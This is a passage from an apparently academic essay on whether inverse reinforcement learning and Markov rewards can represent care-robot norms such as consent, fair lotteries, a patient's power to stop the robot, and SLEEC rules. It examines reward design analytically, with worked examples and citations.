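| 0.01 | 0.01 | 25.3% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 42.4% | 5% |

With the original signal rate and $\delta=0.05$, the errors of a robot that repeats its last action last an average of 4.3 steps, compared with about one step for a robot with memory. If the first robot accidentally starts washing a person after a refusal, it will often keep washing until the person refuses again.

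Once actions can misfire, no policy is certain to obey the norm, so policies have to be compared by how badly they violate it. Kasenberg and colleagues do this with a violation cost, the smallest number of steps one would have to delete from a sequence for the rest to satisfy the norm, with later steps counting for less. The share of wrong steps is a cruder measure, but it is enough to show what the state leaves out. When the person is silent and the robot has just given care, the state is the same whether the person consented earlier or the robot has just misfired after a refusal. The right action differs between these cases, and no reward on the six states can make the robot do as well as one with memory.

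### One bit for consent

The consent automaton, like the refusal automaton, needs only two conditions, "in force" and "not in force". It reads the signal at each step before the robot acts.

| Condition before the signal | Person consents | Person withdraws | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| in force | in force | not in force | in force |
| not in force | in force | not in force | not in force |

Starting it in "not in force" follows the stricter wording of the norm, which requires the robot to wait for consent before beginning. An automaton for the LTL formula would need at least a third condition to cover the time before any signal, when the formula permits either action.

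The product process combines the robot's six states with the automaton's two conditions. A consent signal always puts consent in force and a withdrawal always ends it, so four of the twelve combinations are impossible and eight states remain. The product is an ordinary MDP. From any state in which consent is in force, it remains in force at the next step with probability 0.9, no matter how long ago the person gave it.

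The example below shows what the extra bit does after a misfire. The person withdraws consent at step 1, and both robots misfire at step 2.

| Step | Signal | Consent | Robot that repeats its last action | Robot with the consent bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | withdrawn | not in force | no care | no care |
| 2 | none | not in force | care (misfire) | care (misfire) |
| 3 | none | not in force | care | no care |
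| 4 | none | not in force | care | no care |
| 5 | withdrawn | not in force | no care | no care |

If the robot gets a reward of 1 for choosing care when consent is in force and for choosing no care when it isn't, the right choice is the only optimal one in every state. If actions never misfire, this reward also represents the stricter norm exactly.

With the extra bit, even a state-only reward would have worked in the 2018 experiment. Suppose the reward is 1 in every state where *careGiven* agrees with the consent bit and 0 in all others. Since consent stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9, the right action earns 0.9 on average at the next step and the wrong action earns 0.1. The original experiment could therefore have been repaired either by letting the reward depend on the action or by adding the bit and keeping the reward state-only.

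A learner that has the consent bit might still fail to use it. In demonstrations without mistakes, *careGiven* and the consent bit agree on every silent step after the first signal. The demonstrator could be following the person's last signal or continuing whatever it was doing. Both rules fit the data, and they lead to different actions only after a mistake. A learner with a separate number for each state-action pair has no evidence about a silent state in which the robot has just given care against a refusal. A demonstrator who reached for the cloth by mistake and then put it down would supply that evidence.

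A state-only reward happens to avoid this problem. Under it, the advantage of giving care depends on the consent bit and not on the robot's last action, so what the learner infers from ordinary refusals also applies to the state after a slip. Restricting the reward to states ruined the original experiment, but it would help once the state was complete.

### "Add it to the state space"

Kasenberg and colleagues expect advocates of IRL to suggest including the person's current consent in the state. They agree that this would solve the example, but object that neither a robot learning unfamiliar norms nor its designers will know in advance what to add to the state. They argue that anyone who thinks IRL is sufficient must be relying on at least one of three assumptions.

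Kasenberg and colleagues think the assumption that designers will foresee every morally relevant fact about the past is almost certainly false outside narrow domains. They add that knowing which parts of history matter to an unknown norm is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm", so there would be nothing left for IRL to learn.

The first half of this is persuasive for unwritten norms, such as a ward's custom of letting a patient sleep in after a bad night, but much less so for consent. In *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) use tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to explain to robot designers how consent works. They list the power to revoke consent at any time among its established features. A designer of care robots has good reason to expect that past consent and refusals will matter.

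A designer who stores the person's last signal in a consent bit removes one obstacle to learning the norm, but hasn't specified how the robot should act on that signal. The robot still has to learn that it should give care after consent and withhold it after refusal, and how much worse unwanted care is than neglect. It may also have to learn when another duty takes priority.

The example also shows that information can get into the state without anyone planning it. Kasenberg and colleagues included *careGiven* so that the formula could refer to the robot's actions, and it happened to encode the person's preference too. Such accidents are unreliable, though, and this one stops working as soon as actions can misfire.

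Another assumption is that the state will contain everything that could turn out to be relevant. It would then have to store the whole history, and Kasenberg and colleagues repeat their 2017 objection that no state would ever recur. The arithmetic supports this objection if the robot learns about each history separately. With three possible signals per step, there are $3^{30}$ signal sequences of 30 steps, or about 200 trillion, and the robot in the experiment has 30 demonstrations.

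An intermediate option is to store only the signals from the last $k$ steps, including the present one. If the robot doesn't use its own past actions, it has to guess only when all $k$ steps were silent, so its error rate is $(1-2\varepsilon)^k/2$. That is 40 percent for $k=1$, 16 percent for $k=5$, 5 percent for $k=10$ and 0.6 percent for $k=20$. But the number of possible signal sequences grows quickly, to 59,049 for ten steps and about 3.5 billion for twenty. No fixed window removes the error entirely, because the refusal may have come before the window began, but the automaton does so with two conditions.

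A learner could also look for features that many histories share, such as which signal came last, and apply what it learned from one history to another. This makes long histories usable as input, but it still assumes that the robot can work out what to remember.

Kasenberg and colleagues describe this as a mechanism that changes the state space while the robot learns, to store the history the new norm requires. They say norm inference already does this, because each candidate formula comes with its own automaton. They concede that other methods could learn a memory and a reward together, for example by using a recurrent neural network, which carries internal values from each step to the next.

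This concession is the most important part of the reply because it limits the claim to IRL with a fixed state. Kasenberg and colleagues worry that a recurrent network would be too hard to interpret for use in ethics. They may be right, but that is an objection about accountability, not a reason to think the network couldn't learn to respect consent.

Their evidence for norm inference in this example is also indirect. The IRL algorithm failed in practice, but Kasenberg and colleagues do not report running norm inference on the demonstrations, which came from a demonstrator that already had the formula. They say the method could find the norm in principle but would take a long time because the norm is complex. The formula has 15 symbols, counting each operator and each use of a proposition, and the method searches among formulas by genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines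 candidates. The paper's only norm-inference experiment uses a grid world in which the demonstrator follows a reward and no norm.

### Where the propositions come from

A critic could also raise the point about foresight against norm inference, since the method can learn the consent norm only if someone has chosen the propositions *careGiven*, *consentGiven* and *consentWithdrawn*. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that relying on ready-made propositions may be unrealistic. They answer that IRL usually needs ready-made features too, and that the deep-learning methods used to extract features from raw sensor data might also find propositions. They admit this could make the resulting norms harder to interpret.

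The comparison is fair within limits, but norm inference has one advantage, which is that its designers have to name the events that matter but not how those events combine over time. Given the two consent signals, it can evaluate "care until the person withdraws consent", "care only at the step after consent" and "no care after a second withdrawal", and it builds the memory for each. An IRL designer has to anticipate the combination as well. However, the designers of the 2018 example made much of the moral judgment themselves, because they had already decided that consent was what mattered when they chose two consent signals as the robot's vocabulary.

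Two signals are also too few to represent real consent. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish cues by which a person grants consent, denies it, revokes it, withholds it for now or attaches conditions to it. Their example is a waiter refilling a glass of wine, but the same distinctions apply to washing a patient.

| Cue | What a patient might say | What the robot must remember |
|---|---|---|
| grants consent | "Yes, go ahead." | consent is in force |
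| denies consent | "No, thank you." | consent is not in force |
| revokes consent | "Stop now." | consent is not in force |
| withholds consent | "Not yet." | consent is not in force, and the robot should ask again later |
| sets a condition | "Only if the water is warm." | the condition, and whether it holds |

The original automaton can handle granting, denying and revoking consent. "Not yet" needs another state, because the robot should come back later, whereas after a plain refusal it might leave the matter to the patient. Consent also applies to particular acts. If a patient can separately allow washing, dressing and feeding, the robot needs three bits to track the eight possible combinations. The memory remains manageable, but each addition requires a proposition that the two-signal vocabulary lacks.

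Silence is harder to handle because the 2018 model assumes that the last signal always matches what the person wants. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who says nothing while the driver takes a route through a neighbourhood that she associates with past trauma. Her face or averted eyes might show her reluctance, but a robot that detects only explicit signals would record no change. In tort law, they explain, actual consent is a person's willingness, separate from any words or gestures that express it. The automaton stores what the person last communicated, and the person's willingness can change without any event that the automaton can detect. Valid consent also has other requirements, such as the capacity to give it.

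Arnold and Scheutz, two members of the group, later argued in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that existing approaches to machine ethics, whether based on logic or on data, have not dealt with the "spirit of a norm", which a rigid interpretation often misses. A fixed list of propositions encourages such an interpretation. If *consentGiven* and *consentWithdrawn* are the only signals available, the robot has to treat "only if the water is warm" as one or the other. If it treats the condition as consent, it may wash the patient in cold water, and if it treats it as a refusal, it will not wash the patient even when the water is warm.

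## Norms about consistency, fair lots, priority and the patient's power to stop

The learner in the 2018 experiment failed because its reward could not depend on the action, and in the two modified versions the state left out the person's last signal. Suppose instead that the state describes everything in the room at present, and the reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Some ordinary care norms would still be hard to represent, and remembering the past helps with only some of them.

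### Keeping to one way of asking

A robot asks a patient for consent twice a day, before washing her in the morning and before undressing her in the evening. It can ask aloud or hold up a card for her to point to. Switching methods confuses her, so the robot may use either one but must not mix them. The state records whether it is morning or evening, and the day continues in the same way whichever method the robot uses.

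There are four deterministic stationary routines. If the robot uses method $m$ in the mornings and method $e$ in the evenings, its total reward from the first morning onwards is

$$V(m,e)=\frac{R(\textit{morning},m)+\gamma R(\textit{evening},e)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The total is a morning part plus an evening part, so

$$V(\textit{speech},\textit{speech})+V(\textit{card},\textit{card})=V(\textit{speech},\textit{card})+V(\textit{card},\textit{speech})$$

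If the two consistent routines tie for the highest total reward, both mixed routines tie with them, so no Markov reward on this state is exact. A reward of 1 for speaking and 0 for using the card is sufficient. The robot then always speaks, which obeys the norm, although the norm also permits always using the card.

Abel and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove their theorem that some sets of acceptable policies have no exact reward. The theorem also covers tasks defined by a ranking of policies or of fixed-length trajectories. Their environment has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one of the states. If we swap the names of the actions in one state, this requirement becomes the norm about speech and cards. They also mention an agent on a grid that may move in any direction but must always move in the same one.

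The theorem establishes only that such cases exist. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates it informally as if every finite environment had a set of policies that no Markov reward can express. This is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, a reward of 0 for acceptable actions and −1 for all others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a more general rule. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward exactly when each state has its own list of permitted actions and the set contains all the policies that keep to those lists, and only those. (Optimal here has to mean optimal from every state, because choices in states that a policy never reaches don't affect its total reward.) The rule holds because an action in a given state has the same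 value under every optimal policy. An action that is optimal in the evening therefore stays optimal whatever the robot does in the mornings. The consistency norm doesn't fit this rule because the method permitted in the evening depends on the method the robot used that morning.

Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, under which acceptable policies can earn different amounts as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. A reward for each visit meets this standard for the earlier norm about looking in on a patient on at least one of two rounds, because all three permitted routines then earn more than skipping both. The weaker standard doesn't help with the norm about speech and cards because, by the equation above, the two consistent routines cannot both earn more than both mixed ones.

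### Testing whether a reward exists

The algorithm by Abel and colleagues decides whether a list of acceptable policies has an exact reward by comparing them only with their "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because one can make any policy optimal by improving one action at a time. An unacceptable policy improved this way has to pass through the fringe before it becomes acceptable, so acceptable policies that all beat the fringe also beat every other unacceptable policy.

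The algorithm then solves a linear program. It looks for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same total and exceed every fringe policy by a margin $\epsilon$, and it makes $\epsilon$ as large as possible. For speech and cards, the fringe consists of the two mixed routines. The program requires

$$V(\textit{speech},\textit{card})+\epsilon\le V(\textit{speech},\textit{speech})\quad\text{and}\quad V(\textit{card},\textit{speech})+\epsilon\le V(\textit{card},\textit{card})$$

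Adding these and using the earlier equation gives $2\epsilon\le 0$, so the algorithm reports that no exact reward exists.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the list of policies, but the list can be very long. An environment with 20 states and 3 actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, and a lenient norm may permit most of them. Abel and colleagues also prove that a version of the problem in which the reward can take only finitely many values is NP-hard, so it is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm.

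To see how common the failure is, they tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each of many settings. The standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and the standard set contained two policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no exact reward, and the share with an exact reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The rule about separate lists explains this trend. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies, which form 3,240 pairs. If every policy visits every state, only the 324 pairs that differ in a single state have an exact reward, which is 10 percent. Real norms are not random, though, so the figure is weak evidence of how many care norms have an exact reward.

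### Remembering the method

A learner may fail to learn consistency even though a sufficient reward exists. Suppose it watches many care workers, half of whom always ask aloud while the other half always use the card. In the pooled records, each method accounts for half of the morning occasions and half of the evening ones. A maximum-entropy learner would then pick a method at random each time, with a 1 in 512 chance of keeping to one method for ten occasions. If the learner instead maximises the fitted reward, small estimation errors break the tie separately for mornings and evenings, so it may well use one method in the morning and the other in the evening.

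This can be fixed by adding to the state a record of the method the robot used first, which can be none yet, speech or card. A reward of −1 for using a method other than the recorded one, and 0 otherwise, then represents the norm exactly, because both methods are optimal on the first occasion and only the recorded one is optimal afterwards. The consent automaton supplied this kind of memory for refusals, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines as supplying memory for the same purpose.

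### Drawing lots

Two residents ring at the same moment with equally urgent needs. The ward requires the robot to draw lots to decide whom to help first, so it must go to each of them first with probability one half. No single sequence of events breaks this rule, because either order could result from a fair draw. Whether the robot follows the rule depends on the probabilities in its policy.

Let $x$ be the probability that the robot goes to resident A first, and let $G_A$ and $G_B$ be the expected totals that follow from each choice. The robot's expected total is

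$$V(x)=xG_A+(1-x)G_B$$

This is a straight line in $x$. If $G_A$ is larger, the only optimal policy is always to help A first, and if $G_B$ is larger, it is always to help B first. If they are equal, every $x$ is optimal, including those two extremes. No Markov reward is sufficient, so none is exact. Skalse and Abate make the same point about rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes choosing each move with equal probability the only optimal policy.

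A reward that scores whole histories can't make drawing lots the only optimal choice either. A robot that chooses at random could make all its random draws before the shift begins and then follow the results as fixed instructions. Its expected total reward is the average over all the sets of instructions it might draw, and at least one set must do as well as the average. So whenever a robot that draws lots is optimal, some robot that never chooses at random is optimal too. This holds even if the rewards themselves are random, since the robot still maximises their average.

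Memory would let the robot alternate which resident comes first, and a reward for alternating is easy to write. Over many calls, each resident would come first half the time. But on any evening, one of them would have no chance of coming first, and both could know in advance which one. Alternating would be a reasonable substitute for lots if the ward chose lots only to share the waiting equally, but not if it wanted both residents to have the same chance every time.

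Another solution is to move the randomness out of the policy and into a device that draws one of the two names and that the robot cannot influence. The norm then becomes a condition on sequences. When both residents ring, the robot must draw once and go first to the resident whose name comes up. The state has to hold the result until the robot has helped that resident, and the reward has to penalize both drawing again and ignoring the result. With those additions, a sufficient reward exists.

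An engineer could also switch the robot to the maximum-entropy objective, which adds a bonus for random behaviour. When two residents ring at once and $G_A=G_B$, the only optimum is then $x=\tfrac12$, as desired. However, the bonus applies to every decision, including whether to wash a patient who has refused, where randomness is unwanted. If washing her scores 5 units lower than holding back and the bonus has a weight of 1, the robot will wash her anyway with probability $1/(1+e^5)$, or about 0.7 percent.

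### The power to stop

Many people would say that a patient must be able to halt a procedure at any moment. This means that she must always have a way to tell the robot to stop, and that the robot must stop when she does. If a robot washes a patient who cannot speak while her call button is out of reach, it breaks this norm, even if she is content throughout and the record of the wash contains no ignored request.

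Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*, because they concern what could happen as well as what does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state, whether or not the agent ever does. They represent modal tasks with a modal reward $R^{\Diamond}(s,a,P)$, which depends on the transition function $P$ as well as on the state and action. Replacing the learned reward with an LTL formula would not capture these norms either, because LTL formulas describe only the sequence of events that takes place. Skalse and Abate point to computation tree logic, which can describe the different ways events could unfold from a given moment.

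They prove that for any modal reward and any one transition function, some ordinary Markov reward orders all policies in the same way. But unless the modal reward is vacuous, no single ordinary reward orders the policies correctly under every transition function. A modal reward is vacuous if some ordinary reward matches it under every transition function, so the second result follows directly from the definition, as they acknowledge in their proof. The substantive step is showing that a particular norm is not vacuous.

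An ordinary reward can fail to represent the norm that a patient must be able to stop the robot. For example, on each of two wards, a robot can wash a patient in a hoist or a bath chair. The stop button would halt only the hoist on the north ward and only the chair on the south ward. The patient never presses the button, so each policy produces the same sequences of events, with the same probabilities, on both wards. Any ordinary reward therefore gives each policy the same expected total on both. But the norm requires the hoist on the north ward and the chair on the south ward, so a reward that favours the right choice on one ward favours the wrong choice on the other. A reward on whole histories fails for the same reason.

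On the north ward alone, an engineer can solve the problem by hand by labelling every state in which the patient is in the chair as "cannot be stopped" and penalizing entry into those states. The first part of the theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists for that ward. But if the hospital moves the robot to the south ward with the same labels, the robot avoids the chair, which the patient could stop, and uses the hoist, which the patient could not. Skalse and Abate object that labelling takes a lot of work and detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to do without. That objection is not very serious in a hospital that inspects its equipment anyway, but it is much more serious for a robot that works in a different private home every day.

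Abel and colleagues prove a related result, that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Their proof considers only rewards that depend on the state alone. A reward that depended on the action could express the task in both of their environments, but no such reward works for the two wards.

An engineer might penalize the robot by 100 each time a patient presses the stop button and the robot carries on. If patients press it in one wash out of a thousand, using equipment that ignores the button lowers the robot's reward by 0.1 per wash on average. The robot will use that equipment whenever the time saved adds more than 0.1 to its reward. This penalty therefore protects the power to stop less when patients use it rarely, and it gives no protection to a patient who is too intimidated to press the button.

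A better approach is to include in the state whether the stop button works. A reward based on that feature carries over to any ward where the robot can detect it accurately. To check the button, the robot could simply ask the patient to press it before every wash and store the result. The test gives the robot a past event to remember as evidence that the patient could stop the wash. This evidence is imperfect because the button can still slip out of reach during the wash.

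Skalse and Abate also sketch, but have not implemented, a method for learning modal tasks. Alongside its main task, the agent would estimate how well it could carry out some other task from each state, such as returning to the start. Its reward for the main task would shrink wherever that estimate was low. They note that their scheme arguably doesn't cover an instruction never to enter a state where the agent could not receive a feedback signal, because that instruction makes sense only with more than one agent. The patient's power to stop the robot closely resembles this instruction. An estimate of how easily the robot can stop itself does not measure whether the patient can make it stop.

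### Consent before speed

A hospital may also want consent to take priority over speed, so that a robot never washes a patient who has refused, however much time that would save. A penalty of 11 for each breach deters a robot that would gain 10 in reward by ignoring a refusal, but not one that would gain 100 on a busy morning. Adding memory would not fix this, because the robot already has a record of the refusal.

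In a finite environment that the engineer knows completely, a large enough penalty ensures that every optimal policy has the fewest possible breaches. Let $D$ be the largest difference in time-related reward between any two policies. Consider the expected number of breaches under each deterministic stationary policy, discounted in the same way as the reward, and let $\delta$ be the gap between the lowest number and the next lowest. Any penalty above $D/\delta$ is sufficient. If $D=10$ and $\delta=0.001$, this threshold is 10,000. Choosing the penalty this way requires knowing $D$ and $\delta$.

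Skalse and Abate prove a stronger result about priorities, covering the ordering of all policies and not just the best ones. In a ranked, or lexicographic, objective, one goal comes first and another only breaks ties. No Markov reward orders all policies as such an objective does if at least two of its goals are nontrivial and are neither equivalent nor exact opposites. This follows from a more general result that a single reward can reproduce only those combinations of goals that add them up with fixed weights.

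The difference shows up in three robots, judged with a penalty of 10,000 per breach.

| Robot | Expected breaches | Reward for speed | Total with the penalty | Place under the ranked objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick, never ignores a refusal | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1st |
| slow, never ignores a refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2nd |
| quick, very rarely ignores a refusal | 0.00001 | 10 | 9.9 | 3rd |

The two methods agree on the best robot but rank the other two differently. A larger penalty would not remove the disagreement, because a robot that ignored refusals even more rarely would again score higher than the slow one. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ordering because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

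The ranked objective may not give the better answer here. Many patients would prefer a quick robot that makes a mistake once in 100,000 shifts to one that leaves them waiting every day. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives an exact condition under which a ranking is unavoidable. Under this condition, called "Safety First", any chance of a certain unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than none, whatever else is at stake. Anyone with such preferences needs two numbers to compare options, the probability of avoiding the unsafe outcome and the expected reward if it is avoided. They use the second only when the options are equal on the first.

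Taken literally, this condition means that if a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of mishearing a refusal during any wash, the best policy under the ranked objective is never to wash anyone. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that ranked objectives suit only goals that people will not trade off, which may be less common in practice, and that computing good policies for them is still difficult. They also concede that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, as in the calculation with $D$ and $\delta$.

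The other common alternative is a constraint, where the robot maximises speed while keeping the expected number of breaches within a limit. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward cannot reproduce the ordering of policies that a constraint produces either, outside special cases such as a limit that every policy meets. Suppose a quick wash carries a 10 percent risk of a breach, a slow wash carries none, and the limit is 1 percent. The best policy then chooses the quick wash at random one time in ten, which brings the overall risk to exactly 1 percent.

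| Method | How the robot chooses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| penalty | subtracts a fixed amount for each breach | a large enough gain outweighs it |
| constraint | maximises speed within a limit on expected breaches | someone must set the limit, and the best policy may have to be random and may depend on where the robot starts |
| ranking | minimises breaches and uses speed only to break ties | the smallest risk of a breach outweighs any benefit |

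By contrast, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that with a ranked objective and discounting, a finite environment always has a deterministic stationary policy that is best from every starting state. If the robot can avoid breaches entirely, a ranking that puts avoiding them first leads to the same conduct as a constraint that allows none. If some risk of a breach is unavoidable, no policy satisfies the constraint, but the ranking still selects the policies with the least risk. Some norm learners estimate weights for conflicting norms from demonstrations, but a weight, like a penalty, sets a rate at which one thing can be traded for another.

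Neither method removes the need for memory. Shakerinava and colleagues' theorem for sequences assumes that past events don't affect preferences about what happens next. A refusal does affect them, so a robot that ranks consent above speed still needs the consent bit in its state.

### The assumptions behind a single reward

Defenders of reward can reply that these examples show only a poor choice of state or objective. They start from the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Abel and Ho report a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues on exactly when this works. Given a particular way of deriving preferences between policies from preferences between outcomes, a Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical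 axioms for choices under uncertainty, and the fifth concerns time.

Two of the classical axioms, that preferences be complete and free of cycles, cause no difficulty here. Each of the other three conflicts with one of the care norms.

| Axiom | What it requires | The norm that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| independence | combining two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better | lots: the ward has no preference about who comes first, yet it prefers a fair draw to either fixed order |
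| continuity | if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | priority: no gamble that risks washing a patient after a refusal is as good as a slow wash with consent |
| temporal $\gamma$-indifference | putting the same event before two futures multiplies the difference between them by $\gamma$, whatever the event is | consistency: the choice between speech and card makes no difference until the robot has used one of them |

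The conflict over time disappears when the description of an event includes whether the robot has changed its method. The other two conflicts remain no matter how much the robot remembers, because they concern how people value risks. The power to stop doesn't appear in the table because the axioms apply to preferences about what happens, and the same things happen on both wards.

The defence is therefore strong when the designer already knows the norm. She can add the remembered method to the state, install a device for drawing lots, test the stop button before each wash, and calculate a large enough penalty or use a ranked objective. Abel and Ho classify temporal logic, constraints and ranked objectives as more expressive than Markov reward, but note that Markov rewards are convenient to compute with. They treat the choice among these languages as a trade-off between expressiveness and ease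 of use.

An IRL learner's designer, by contrast, fixes the state and the form of the objective before the learner sees any behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that most reward-learning algorithms fit a single Markov reward and so start from the wrong model when people's preferences don't have that form. Suppose such a learner watches workers draw lots on a hundred occasions when the same two residents call at once, and each resident comes first fifty times. It can at best infer that the two choices are equally good, and a robot that maximises that reward may go to the same resident first every time.

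## Rules that oblige a care robot to ask, inform and report

Much of a care worker's job is talking. She asks before undressing someone, explains what she is about to do, and reports falls. Several research groups have written duties like these as explicit rules for care robots. These rules show what a learned reward would have to represent.

SLEEC rules take their name from the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they are meant to cover. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, proposed a way of deriving them and tried it on a robot that helps a person dress at home. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers start from a broad principle, such as autonomy. They choose a more concrete proxy for it, such as consent, and match that to a robot capability, such as speech recognition. This gives them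 a simple rule, which they check for problems and refine by adding exceptions.

One of their simple rules requires the robot to inform the user when it can't find a garment. Another requires it to open the curtains when the user asks, which is a problem if the user is undressed. In a fuller version of the curtain rule, which *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) reproduces, the robot keeps the curtains closed when the user is undressed and explains why, but opens them if the user is "highly distressed".

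The clearest published example for home care is ALMI, a project that built a prototype robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) give three of ALMI's rules, all with the same form, in a formal language close to English. The rule about meals reads "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater".

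| Rule | Trigger | Response | Time limit | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | the scheduled mealtime arrives | tell the user | 10 minutes | if the user is occupied, remind her later |
| R2 | the smoke alarm sounds | call emergency support | 2 minutes | none |
| R3 | the robot sees a person on the floor | call emergency support | 4 minutes | if the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

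*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the time limits exactly. If a trigger occurs at time $\tau$, a robot obeys "do $e$ within $t$" if it does $e$ at least once between $\tau$ and $\tau+t$. It obeys "not $e$ within $t$" if it never does $e$ in that interval.

A robot can easily comply with a rule like R1 without fulfilling the rule's purpose. If the user is occupied at mealtime, the robot complies by issuing the event *RemindLater*, but none of the three rules then obliges it to come back and remind her.

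### Checking the rules against each other

People with very different expertise write these rules, which often clash. *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that turns each rule into a model of the sequences of events it allows, including the ticks of a clock. For each pair of rules that share an event or a measurement, the tool looks for a deadlock, a point where any next event, even another tick, would break a rule.

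Among nine rules for the dressing robot, the tool found four conflicting pairs and two redundant pairs. In one conflicting pair, a rule requires the robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, and another forbids opening them if the user is undressed. The tool returned a sequence that exposes the conflict, in which the user asks, she is undressed, and three seconds pass. In a redundant pair, one rule adds nothing to the other. For example, a rule that the robot must finish dressing the user at some point adds nothing to a rule that it must finish within two minutes.

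Comparing rules in pairs misses some faults, so Feng and colleagues check the whole set together. Teams that included ethicists, lawyers and engineers used their method in nine case studies covering 233 rules and found 62 problems. In one example, two rules each look sensible: the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and it must leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The rules don't contradict each other, but together they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can never stay with a fallen user for half an hour. The check finds this problem only because someone has stated that staying for half an hour is desirable.

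One of the two faults that Calinescu and colleagues report in the ALMI rules is a conflict between R2 and R3, which arises if a person falls and refuses a call for help and the smoke alarm then sounds. They say that the ban on calling lasts three minutes and that the conflict can occur at any point in that time, but in R3 as printed the ban lasts four minutes. An alarm $a$ minutes after the fall requires a call by minute $a+2$, so under the printed rule the conflict occurs only if $a\le 2$.

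They suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. If the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not yet called, it has 30 seconds left to call, all inside the ban. The robot can avoid this by calling as soon as the alarm sounds. The runtime safeguard that Calinescu and colleagues describe also avoids it, because a smoke alarm overrides the refusal.

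The other fault is more serious. An unconscious person cannot assent, so R3 forbids the robot to call for help when she most needs it. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot now needs a way to test this, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

Even under the revised rule, a refusal expires when the minute is up. The rule then neither requires nor forbids a call, although the person has not changed her mind. A countdown has replaced the consent bit, which would have preserved her refusal until she withdrew it. That may be defensible for a call after a fall, but it would be a bad model of consent to washing.

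### What valid consent requires

For the ALMI robot, assent is a single true-or-false reading, but official guidance requires much more. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, treats consent in its *Regulation 11* guidance as a process that continues throughout care. Under the NHS's public guide *Consent to treatment*, last reviewed in December 2022, consent must be voluntary, informed and given by someone with the capacity to decide. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, adds that capacity relates to a specific decision at a particular time.

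| Requirement | What it means in care | What a robot would need |
|---|---|---|
| information | staff explain the treatment, its risks and benefits, the alternatives, and what happens without it | a record of what it has explained |
| understanding | the person understands the explanation and can use it to decide | an estimate of something it cannot observe |
| voluntariness | staff, friends and family do not pressure the person | evidence about conversations it may not have heard |
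| capacity | the person is able to make this decision now | a fresh judgment for each decision |
| scope | agreement covers a particular treatment | a separate record for each procedure |
| withdrawal | the person can withdraw consent at any time | a record that can change during the procedure |

Under the CQC guidance, a person can consent without speaking, for example by rolling up a sleeve for a blood pressure check. A spoken "yes" is not always enough, because the guidance also expects whoever explains the treatment to know enough to answer questions about it. A robot that can't do this might have to fetch a nurse before asking for consent.

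If an adult with capacity refuses treatment, staff must respect the refusal even if she will die without it. If she is unconscious and needs emergency treatment to survive, staff may treat her without consent, but under the NHS guide they should explain the reasons fully once she has recovered. That may be days after the treatment, when nothing in the room shows that she was treated without consent.

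### Consent as an exception to other norms

Sarathy and colleagues explain that consent matters so much to the other norms of care because it can make acceptable what is normally wrong, such as touching a stranger's body, taking her clothes or entering her room. In SLEEC terms, consent works like an "unless" clause attached to a prohibition. Sarathy and colleagues suggest building robots with similar rules that connect signs of consent to the conduct those signs permit.

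Sarathy and colleagues' account of tort law also covers cases where the person has not actually consented. *Apparent consent* exists when someone reasonably but wrongly believes that another person has consented, as when a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure without knowing that she hates being touched. The law may excuse the nurse, but Sarathy and colleagues still regard the act as morally wrong. *Presumed consent* exists when someone knows that the other person hasn't consented but reasonably believes that she would if he could ask her. This usually happens in emergencies, and it is the idea missing from the original R3. *Constructive consent* is a rare and controversial category in which the law allows a minor imposition despite an explicit objection, as when a police officer keeps a driver at the scene of an accident until it is safe to leave.

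A robot that takes a patient's arm may be in any of these situations, depending on what she has said, what the robot reasonably believes, and whether there is time to ask. The CQC guidance also forbids unsafe care even if the person agrees to it. A learner would therefore have to recover a prohibition, an exception for consent, and exceptions to that exception.

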